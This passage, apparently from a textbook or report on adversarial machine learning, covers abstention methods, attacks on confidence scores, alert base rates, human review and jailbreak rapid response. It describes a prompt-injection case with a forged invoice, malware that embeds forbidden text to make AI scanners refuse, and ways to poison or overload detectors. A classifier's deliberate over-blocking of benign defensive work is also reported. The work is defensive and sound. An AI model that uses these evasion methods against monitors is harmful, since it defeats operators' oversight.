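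They also tried to fix the problem by training on noise. In the simpler version, the developer adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The stronger version uses PGD, the search from adversarial training, to find the image near each noise image on which the network is most confident, and trains on that instead. The table shows average confidence for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Equal probabilities would give 0.10.

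| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Training on worst-case noise did not reduce accuracy on clean images and nearly eliminated high-confidence predictions on noise. It had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like CIFAR-10's but show different things. Average confidence on attacked images fell to 0.63, but the area under the ROC curve was only 0.51, so a confidence threshold could separate attacked images from clean ones barely better than chance.

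### Training for low confidence on attacks

Low confidence on noise doesn't carry over well to attacked photographs, so a developer can train for low confidence on the attacks themselves. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) did this in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* by modifying ordinary adversarial training, which trains the network to give the right label with high confidence everywhere in the perturbation set.

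They argue that a network shouldn't extend high confidence beyond that set. Far enough from a picture of a frog there are pictures of trucks, so the network can't stay confident of "frog" all the way there. "Don't know" is a sensible answer in between, so a network that learns to become unsure near the edge of the set is more likely to respond sensibly outside it.

Each training batch is half clean images and half attacked ones. The attack looks for the altered image with the highest confidence in a wrong class, because a wrong answer with low confidence would be rejected anyway. The network then learns to give the following probabilities for an image with a change $\delta$:

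$$\lambda\,\text{(right label)} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{(equal probabilities)}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

With ten classes and an unchanged image, the target for the right class is 1. The target falls to 0.41 when the largest change to any pixel is a tenth of $\varepsilon$, and to 0.10, the same as for every other class, when it is half of $\varepsilon$.

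Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system kept 99% of the clean images it classified correctly. This required no examples of attacks. They trained on $L_\infty$ attacks alone and tested on several other kinds, including attacks that could alter any ten pixels completely and attacks that could redraw a border three pixels wide. The table gives the error rate after rejection, so an attack counts as successful only if the system accepts the image and labels it wrongly. The networks with ordinary adversarial training could also abstain.

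| Attack | House numbers: ordinary adversarial training | House numbers: low-confidence training | CIFAR-10: ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10: low-confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, used in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $L_\infty$, twice as large | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$ | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$ | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
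| Any ten pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

On images of house numbers, the method helped against every attack, and it helped most against some attacks that were absent from training. The CIFAR-10 results were more mixed. The method did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack both had trained on, and neither gave much protection when that attack was doubled in size. Against $L_2$ attacks, the method nearly halved the error rate, but the attacker still succeeded on more than half the images.

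It also compared well with training on several attacks at once. Another team's CIFAR-10 network, trained on $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks, had error rates of 88.5% and 68.6% under the $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks in the table. The comparison isn't exact, because those attacks were larger than the ones the network had trained on and its design was different. Still, low confidence seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks better than correct labels do. The error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images before any rejection was also lower, at 10.1% compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training.

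The test was unusually thorough, with 84 attack runs on each image. On house numbers, the best single run succeeded on 23.6% of images, but at least one run succeeded on 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Attacks on the new network are harder to find, which helps the defender but also makes it easier to overestimate the network's robustness. A better search might find more successful attacks.

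At least the CIFAR-10 result against the training attack isn't suspiciously good. Tramèr's theorem about robust detection implies that, given an error rate of 68.4%, a classifier exists with about 32% robust accuracy at half the distance. Mądry and colleagues had already achieved more than that at the full distance.

### Learning which cases to reject

The methods so far apply a threshold to a score the classifier already produces. SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead has a separate output that learns when to abstain. The developer chooses a coverage, such as 70%, and the network learns to classify and to abstain together, minimising the selective risk at that coverage.

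Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tested SelectiveNet on handwritten letters after training it only on lower-case ones. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 0.81% on a test that included capitals, most of which it rejected. On an adversarial test, the error rate was 76.78%. The attacker had found one image of each letter that a classifier got wrong and sent thousands of near-copies of it. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the inputs here, hardly more than the 21% it rejected in the ordinary test, so an operator watching the rejection rate would have noticed little.

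Goldwasser and colleagues point out that with any method that judges inputs one at a time, an attacker who finds a single error the system accepts can repeat it. The copies look suspicious only when seen together. The researchers propose choosing what to reject after looking at the whole batch of test inputs, much as stateful detection compares queries with one another.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

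This approach comes with a guarantee that doesn't limit how the attacker may change an input. The attacker may replace any of the test inputs with anything at all, and may know the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled training examples.
2. Collect the unlabelled test inputs, including any the attacker has changed.
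3. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
4. Reject the inputs on which they disagree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.

This works if the correct rule for labelling inputs is itself one of the classifiers in the search. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, because $h$ makes no mistakes there. If $h$ were wrong on more than $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the search would find the correct rule, or a classifier that disagrees with $h$ even more, and would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many non-adversarial test inputs from the same source.

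With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the share of test inputs that the system accepts and labels wrongly and the share of the original, honest inputs that it would reject are, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the classifiers in the search can be. For very simple classifiers ($d = 10$) and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million.

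The guarantee holds only if the defender has the test inputs before making final decisions, which suits a service that checks uploaded images overnight but not a car approaching a road sign. The correct labels must also follow the same rule as in training, and one of the classifiers in the search must match that rule exactly. If the best available classifier errs on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and needless rejections will both stay below about 3.5%. For a deep network with millions of weights, $d$ is normally so large that the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

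There is no fixed limit on how many inputs the system can reject. If an attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the system may have to reject all of those and a few honest ones. This is reasonable, but it lets an attacker make the system abstain often.

The bound also applies to the error rate across the whole batch, not to each attack. In a batch of a million inputs, an $\epsilon^*$ of 2% permits 20,000 errors, so an attacker who contributes 1% of the batch could succeed every time without exceeding the bound. The guarantee is useful against spam, where the aim is a low overall error rate, but not when a single malicious file can do serious damage.

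### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also comes with a guarantee, and it works with any classifier. The defender sets aside examples with known labels and gives each one a strangeness score, such as its distance from the average of its class. For a new input with strangeness $a$, the p-value for a class is the share of that class's $n$ examples that are at least as strange:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of examples with strangeness} \ge a}{n}$$

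If 6 of 200 malicious files are at least as strange as the new one, its p-value for "malicious" is 0.03. The system lists every label with a p-value above 0.05, and this list contains the right label at least 95% of the time. The system can decide when the list has one label and abstain when it has several or none.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new input could just as well have appeared anywhere among the earlier examples. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the input after the defender has trained the model. Even if the assumption held, the 95% would be an average, so an attacker would only need to find inputs in the other 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes.

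But a broken assumption can itself be a warning. The *credibility* of an answer is the p-value of the predicted class, and in this method *confidence* is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class. Suppose a file has p-values of 0.03 for "malicious" and 0.01 for "harmless". The confidence in "malicious" is 0.99, because the p-value for "harmless" is only 0.01, but the credibility is just 0.03. Low credibility can reveal that the file resembles neither class, because credibility depends on how the file compares with past examples. Softmax could miss this because it only compares the classes with one another.

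### Rejecting malware that has changed

Refusing to decide suits malware detection because detectors become less accurate as malware authors keep changing their programs. Researchers call this change *concept drift*. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes the credibility of each decision and rejects those below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each class. Analysts can then quarantine and examine the rejected programs.

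In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues made the method more practical and tested it more strictly. The original version retrained the detector once for every training example, which they estimated would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their fastest version set aside one group of examples for calibration and took 11.5 hours.

The original test combined two collections of Android apps to imitate drift, which made the later apps unrealistically easy to recognise as different. By one statistical measure, the later apps differed from the training apps nearly four times as much as they did in the newer test. The newer test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated their system on the 2014 apps, then tested it month by month on the later ones. They chose the thresholds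 that gave the best results on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% in calibration. They report that their system outperformed existing methods and also worked on Windows programs and PDF files.

This is good evidence about malware that changes over the years, which is a real form of unseen attack, but weaker evidence about programs designed to get past the rejection rule. For a linear detector, one of the paper's strangeness scores rates programs as stranger the closer they are to the boundary between the classes. If an attacker managed to push a malicious program deep into the harmless side, it would therefore have high credibility. This is the same weakness as in the stop-sign example. A different strangeness score, such as distance from the average of the class, might avoid it.

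*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) still uses Transcend as a standard for comparison. It also describes a 2023 analysis of the same Android data that identified which malware families contributed most to the drift, and a 2025 method by Mishra and Stamp that detects drift without labels by grouping similar programs.

### Language models

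A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens rather than one of a few classes, so it has no single obvious confidence score. Developers mostly use three kinds of score.

The model already computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers therefore get low scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36. Averaging over the tokens avoids this, but the score still depends on the wording as well as the content. If the model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", neither version gets more than 0.5, although there is no doubt about the city.

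Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when they can't see the token probabilities. But the percentage is also generated text, so anything in the prompt that influences the answer can influence the percentage too.

The remaining option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers mean the same thing. The system accepts an answer if, say, nine out of ten name the same city, and abstains if the answers are scattered. This handles differences in wording well but multiplies the computation by the number of samples.

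All three confidence measures can fail together under prompt injection. Suppose an assistant looks up a supplier's bank account in a folder of invoices, and an attacker has planted a forged one. The model copies the false number accurately, so its token probabilities are high. It may well state high confidence too, and all ten samples are likely to give the same number because they draw on the same forged document. Sampling measures how stable the answer is for this input, but it can't detect that the input is forged. Comparing answers based on different documents would be a better test, much as feature squeezing compares answers to different versions of an image.

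Jailbreaks are a more basic problem for abstention because the reply may be entirely correct. A model can give accurate instructions for something dangerous with high confidence. A system can instead abstain based on a guard classifier's estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Google DeepMind's cascade does roughly this when its probe passes cases with middling scores to a language model. This approach is also vulnerable to attacks that receive a confident but wrong score.

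### Attacks on the score itself

An attacker can also change a model's confidence scores without changing its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv did this to image classifiers, raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same, so an operator monitoring accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

The measure of damage is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, which would equal the ordinary error rate if the confidence scores were random. The table gives results on ImageNet when the attacker could change each pixel by at most about 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard CIFAR-10 tests allow changes of up to 8. The attacker did not know the target's weights and used other models to prepare the changes.

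| Classifier and score | Ordinary error rate | Average selective risk before attack | Average selective risk after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| MobileNetV2, agreement over 30 randomised runs | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% |
| Five ResNet-50s, average softmax | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% |

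For the two classifiers based on ResNet-50, the scores became worse than random, so an operator would have done better to ignore them. These were also the cases where the attacker had prepared the changes on models of the same design. When the attacker used only other designs against the group of five, the average selective risk rose to 18.2% instead of 27.9%. Combining several models or several randomised runs helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

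An attacker with full access did more damage. With the same limit on pixel changes, almost all of EfficientNet's 20% most confident answers were wrong. SelectiveNet, which learns when to abstain, was also vulnerable. In one test on CIFAR-10, its error rate on accepted cases rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection to the model they tested.

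An important limitation of the attack is that the attacker has to know which answers are wrong, or have another model that guesses this well, to decide whether to raise or lower each confidence score. But some attackers don't care which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applications its model is most confident about. Somebody who wants the lender to make bad loans could raise the model's confidence in every approval, however likely the applicant is to repay.

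Lowering the scores of correct answers can be harmful too. If the system abstains on many ordinary cases, it becomes less useful, and the people who review those cases have less time for real attacks.

### Whether to hide the score from users

OWASP lists hiding the confidence score among its general controls against malicious inputs, because attackers can use the score to guide their search for such inputs. The exception is when the attacker can read scores from another copy of the model or from a similar one.

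This exception matters in the ImageNet results because the attacker in the table needed only the target's labels and prepared the attack using scores from other models. Hiding the target's scores would have made no difference. Similar models are easy to find for widely used designs and public datasets. A fraud detector trained on a bank's own records is harder to imitate, so the bank gains more by hiding the detector's scores.

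Abstaining can also help an attacker. If the system tells users that it has sent their case for review, they learn that the score fell below the threshold. An attacker can then keep altering an input until the reviews stop. Each query reveals far less than an exact score would, but the attacker can still make progress. Even if the system does not announce a review, the delay may reveal it.

Hiding the confidence score also hurts honest users. Under Chow's rule, the right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which differs between users. A hospital and a photo-sorting app might use the same image classifier and need very different thresholds. If the provider returns only labels, both have to accept the provider's threshold.

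A reasonable compromise is to give exact scores to identified customers who need them and only labels or broad bands, such as "high" and "low", to anonymous users. This slows attackers who depend on queries and leaves more time to detect their repeated queries. Hiding the score doesn't make it more reliable, so it isn't a reason to loosen the threshold.

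## What follows an alert: false alarms, human review and updates

An anomaly detector, a guard classifier or a low confidence score can raise an alert, and somebody then has to decide how to respond. A sensible decision depends on how likely the alert is to be real. For most services, an alert is unlikely to be real because attacks are rare.

### The base-rate calculation

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector flags, and $f$ the false positive rate. The precision is then

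$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks. If its detector flags 90% of attacks and 0.05% of harmless exchanges, it raises about 5,090 alerts, of which only 90, or 1.8%, are attacks. The volumes are assumptions, but 0.05% is roughly the share of live traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system flagged in its trial.

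The table varies the attack rate and the threshold. The detection rates in the last three rows are also invented.

| Attacks a day | Attacks flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.05% | 5,009 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.05% | 5,900 | 900 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.05% | 13,995 | 9,000 | 64% |
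| 100, looser threshold | 97% | 0.5% | 50,097 | 97 | 0.2% |
| 100, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.005% | 570 | 70 | 12% |
| 100, all of an unseen kind | 30% | 0.05% | 5,030 | 30 | 0.6% |

The stricter threshold removes almost 90% of the alerts but misses 20 more attacks a day. In the last row, a new kind of attack gets past the detector 70% of the time, yet the number of alerts falls by only about 1%.

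Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, even a detector that caught both intrusions would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. With a rate of 0.001%, about two thirds would be real. At that lower rate, about 58% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, so the share of real alarms depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. The anomaly detectors whose results Axelsson examined had false positive rates at least ten times too high for his scenario.

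People tend to ignore how rare attacks are, which is called the base-rate fallacy. When they hear that a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags one harmless exchange in 2,000, they assume that an alert is probably real.

### Choosing a response

The operator can block the exchange, but there are milder and harsher options too.

| Response | Effect on a real attack | Cost when the alert is wrong |
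|---|---|---|
| Block the exchange | Stops it, but also tells the attacker that the system noticed | An honest user gets no answer |
| Give a safer fallback, such as a weaker model or an answer without tools | Limits the damage | The user gets a worse answer, perhaps without knowing why |
| Ask for more evidence of identity or purpose | Deters some attackers, though others can lie | The user loses time and privacy, and may have no proof to offer |
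| Queue the case for a person | Holds up the attack, unless the system answers before the review | The user waits and a reviewer's time is wasted |
| Restrict the account | Stops further attempts from that account | The user also loses access for work that raised no alert |

At a precision of 1.8%, blocking every flagged exchange means blocking about 56 harmless ones for each attack. This makes sense only if letting an attack through would do at least 56 times as much harm as blocking an honest user, which is easily true of instructions for a nerve agent but not of a rude joke. Restricting accounts on a single alert would punish up to 56 innocent customers for each attacker, which is hard to justify for almost any harm.

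Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5, which block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger than for earlier models. The classifiers can block even activities that Anthropic lists as benign, such as debugging, analysing logs and taking malware apart to study it, so some of the false alarms affect people who defend computer systems.

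With an AI agent, the operator can respond more narrowly, by holding up one action while the rest of the task continues. Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that read a model's internal signals and can interrupt a reply or block a tool call. Kumari also reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for sensitive tasks. If the alert is wrong, the action is delayed, and an email, for example, might go out an hour late.

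The operator can also wait for another signal before doing anything drastic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For example, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector flags 30% of attackers' sessions and 0.05% of other people's. After one flagged session, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 6%. If the detector flags the next session too, the chance rises to 97%.

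The 97% figure is probably too high because, like the earlier count of flags per account, it assumes that false alarms are independent. Waiting also gives a real attacker another session, so it works against attacks that need many steps but not against those that do their damage in one step.

### How well people judge the alerts

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 5,090 alerts, the service needs about 424 hours of work a day, or 53 people on eight-hour shifts. The stricter threshold would require six people, and the looser one more than 500.

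Most research on how people review alerts comes from security operations centres, where analysts check alarms from an organisation's computer systems. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, who confirmed that their tools produce many false alarms that people have to check by hand. They then interviewed 21 practitioners about the quality of the alarms. Both groups are small, and the study reports what practitioners perceive, so it doesn't establish how many alarms are false.

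It's less clear how much harm false alarms do. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms once most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He found no computer security experiments on this and relied on studies of places like power stations and paper mills. Kokulu and colleagues argued in 2019 that false positives did not significantly affect the operation of the centres they considered, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026).

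In that 2026 study, 12 employees of a working centre were shown real alarms from their own systems and asked whether each indicated a true security problem, and why. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. Experienced people may recognise a familiar false alarm without being able to explain it. That skill is useful on an ordinary day, but there is less reason to trust it against a kind of attack they have never met.

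If reviewers at the chat service were right about 83% of real alerts and 83% of false ones, they would confirm about 75 of the 90 attacks but also wrongly confirm 850 harmless exchanges, so only 8% of the confirmed cases would be real. We can't infer how accurate other reviewers would be from a study of 12 people at one centre, and many false alarms in a chat service may be easier to dismiss. But human review is still subject to the base-rate problem, because reviewers also mistake some harmless exchanges for attacks.

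A reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 98.2% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge reviewers. It would be better to slip known attacks into the queue, ideally including some of a kind the reviewers haven't seen, and count how many they catch.

### Alarms that attackers provoke

Attackers can overload reviewers by sending harmless inputs that look suspicious. If an attacker adds 10,000 of these to the day's 5,090 alerts, reviewers who can check only 5,090 will have to leave the rest. If they choose cases at random, they will see about 30 of the 90 real attacks. Guards who are used to false alarms also react less to real ones. Axelsson traces this observation to 1948.

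Attackers can also exploit automatic responses to alerts without getting anything past the detector. If a service restricts accounts after a few flags, an attacker who gets suspicious text into a company's shared documents might be able to cut off the company's own assistant. If a system sends every low-confidence case to a person, an attacker can stall it by lowering its confidence in ordinary cases.

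Malware authors have begun trying something similar on AI tools that analyse code. The security company ESET described a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained text on a forbidden subject that did not affect how the script ran. ESET believes the text was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. ITmedia, a Japanese technology site, dates the report to 10 September 2026. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) had covered another such case in June.

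ESET describes an attempt but doesn't claim that it worked. Whether such an attempt works depends largely on what the surrounding system does when the AI tool refuses. The malware gets through if the system treats a missing verdict as "no problem found". ESET recommends treating the refusal as a reason for further checks, in which case the odd text makes the file more conspicuous. It also advises against letting any single language model decide that code is safe.

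The safer policy lets anyone who can make the scanner refuse create work for a human reviewer. ESET warns that attackers might steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, to exploit the delay. Operators can limit the damage by grouping similar alerts, so that one decision covers thousands of copies, and by capping how much of the queue one account can fill. An attacker could hide a real attack among the copies, so reviewers should open more than one case from each group.

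### From one attack to an update

Once reviewers have found a real attack of a new kind, the defender can use it to improve the system. The work usually goes like this:

1. Confirm that the input was an attack, and find out which defences it got past.
2. Generate variants of it, since the attacker is unlikely to send exactly the same input again.
3. Retrain a filter or the model itself on the variants, mixed with harmless examples.
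4. Test the new version on older attacks and on ordinary traffic.
5. Deploy it, and watch for a change in alerts and complaints.

Retraining a filter is quicker than retraining the main model and doesn't change the main model's answers. Retraining the main model might remove the weakness itself, but it can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, which makes the fourth step much longer.

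Even for a filter, that step requires a lot of data. Suppose an update doubles the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, adding 5,000 false alerts a day at the chat service. A test of the updated filter on 1,000 harmless prompts would still produce no false alarms about 37% of the time. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points takes roughly 190,000 harmless exchanges.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

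Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a few examples of a jailbreak can help block others like it. They argued that developers who can't build a model that resists every jailbreak should get better at noticing new ones and quickly blocking the whole class each belongs to.

Peng and colleagues' benchmark used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a guard classifier that screened the prompts. The defender saw one or more successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, each making a different harmful request in the same style. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material, and fine-tuning the guard classifier on the imitations together with harmless prompts worked best.

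With only one real example of each strategy, the defender cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by an average of 99.6%. The reduction was 93.6% for a modified version of each strategy that the defender had not seen, such as one with an extra disguise. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, did well on the original strategies, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the modified ones.

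The imitations account for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single real example, attacks from the two test sets combined succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

Fine-tuning only slightly raised the refusal rate on a collection of real, harmless user queries. But the harmless training prompts came from the same collection, which the original guard had probably never seen, so the classifier may partly have learned what those particular queries look like. Refusals of harmless queries could rise more on a different service.

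The 93.6% is good evidence about attackers who tweak a known jailbreak, but much weaker evidence about attacks of an unseen kind, because every modified version belonged to a strategy that the defender had an example of. The modifications were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may design attacks around it.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, first published the following year, use much the same method on a larger scale, but start from written rules instead of observed attacks.

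### Retraining without forgetting

A model that learns to resist a new attack may lose some of its resistance to old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 images in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a network against $L_2$ attacks, then introduced three more: one that warps the image, one with an $L_\infty$ limit and one that changes the colours. After introducing each new attack, they trained the network further, for a tenth as many passes through the data as in the original training.

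In the simplest version, each update used only the newest attack. The first update raised accuracy against warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but lowered accuracy against the original $L_2$ attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. By the end of the sequence, the model had also lost nearly all its resistance to warping.

One remedy is to keep training on the old attacks. Another is to penalise the network when an attack moves its raw scores far from those for the clean image. If $h(x)$ is the list of raw scores, the penalty is

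$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2\Big]$$

It closely resembles the "variation" penalty that Dai and Mittal had proposed with Mahloujifar in 2022, but measures the distance from the clean image instead of the distance between two attacked versions. Dai and colleagues proved that the average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two different attacks satisfy

$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,(R_1 + R_2) + D$$

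Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the values of $R$ for the two attacks, $M$ reflects how sharply the loss responds to the scores, and $D$ accounts for the limited number of images. (These $L_1$ and $L_2$ are losses, not norms.) If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that does well against one can't do much worse against the other.

The table shows how accuracy against warping changed. The last column counts an image only if none of the four attacks fooled the network at the end.

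| What each update trained on | Warping, after learning it | After the $L_\infty$ update | After the colour update | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% |
| One known attack per batch, harder ones more often | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| The same, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
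| Worst known attack for each image | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

Keeping the old attacks in the training data prevented more forgetting than the penalty did, and using both prevented the most. The final row has the best combined accuracy, but its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the row above.

The penalty had its largest effect before any of the updates. A network trained only on $L_2$ attacks with the penalty kept 31.3% accuracy against all four attacks combined, compared with 1.2% without it. Three rounds of updates then raised the 31.3% to only 34.9%. The penalty doubled the initial training time, which seems worthwhile for a defender who doesn't know which attacks to expect. But it still left networks vulnerable. In a comparison of ten networks, each trained on a single attack, with various penalties, the best kept 8.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among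 twelve kinds of attack.

Updating an existing network was also much quicker than training a new one from scratch. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61 hours and reached 37.4%. Using a randomly chosen attack for each batch instead cut the time to 13 hours but lowered the result to 30.8%. On two other image collections, training from scratch gave better results than updating, so the choice depends on how much robustness the defender will give up for a faster fix.

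All these updates assume that the defender knows how the new attack works and can generate as many examples as needed. In practice, the defender may have only a few logged inputs. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) treats this case as a separate and more realistic problem. Peng and colleagues' imitations are one way to tackle it for text.

### Poisoned feedback

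Updates also give attackers a way to influence the defence. Axelsson noted that an attacker might train an anomaly detector to treat malicious activity as normal. If the detector learns from recent traffic it has accepted, the attacker can send inputs just inside the boundary of what it accepts, wait for the boundary to move, and then send inputs slightly further out.

How far this works depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. Take a detector that scores each input with one number and flags anything more than 3 above the average of recently accepted inputs. Honest inputs average 0, and the attacker always sends inputs 2.9 above the current average. If the attacker supplies a share $q$ of the traffic, repeated updates push the average towards

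$$\frac{2.9\,q}{1-q}$$

An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can shift the detector's average by only about 0.3, because legitimate inputs keep pulling it back, but one who sends half the traffic can shift it by 2.9. Detectors that learn a separate "normal" for each account are the most vulnerable, because an attacker who owns the account supplies all its traffic and can move the average as far as they like, given enough time.

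Labels can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. In the earlier example, reviewers who were right 83% of the time confirmed 925 alerts, of which 850 were harmless. If the developer trained the filter to treat all 925 as attacks, 92% of those training examples would be ordinary requests, and the imitation step would then multiply them. Requiring a second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent mistakes to confirm each alert would raise the share of real attacks from 8% to 30%, which is still far too low. It seems better to retrain only on the few cases that an expert has reproduced, and to test every update on a fixed set of trusted examples that no user can influence.

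User reports need the same caution, because an attacker can appeal against a correct block, hoping the developer will record it as a false alarm, or report harmless material as dangerous so that the next version blocks it.

### The period before the fix

The new attack keeps working until the update is in place. Dai, Xiang and colleagues allow for this delay in their definition of a good defence. They set one tolerable error rate for known attacks, a higher one for an attack that has just appeared, and a deadline for reducing the higher rate to the lower one. They think this is a more realistic goal than a model that withstands every attack, since the best defence in a broad benchmark was only 3.3% accurate against the attack it handled worst.

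Faster retraining shortens only part of the time a system is exposed. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak for ten days before anyone notices, and confirming the attack and testing and deploying a fix take another two, not counting training. Cutting the training time from 61 hours to 3 reduces the total from about 14.5 days to 12. Noticing the attack a week earlier would save far more time. Peng and colleagues also stress early discovery, and suggest rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. They add that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single harmful reply could do serious damage before the fix arrives.

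Outside researchers can find jailbreaks before criminals use them, but reporting them is often frustrating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors draw on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit he leads that tests models for developers before release. They write that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updates and don't guarantee any action. They say that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

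### Ranking fixes by severity

Without a common scale, developers can argue indefinitely about what to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

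| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model helps about as much as one without safeguards |
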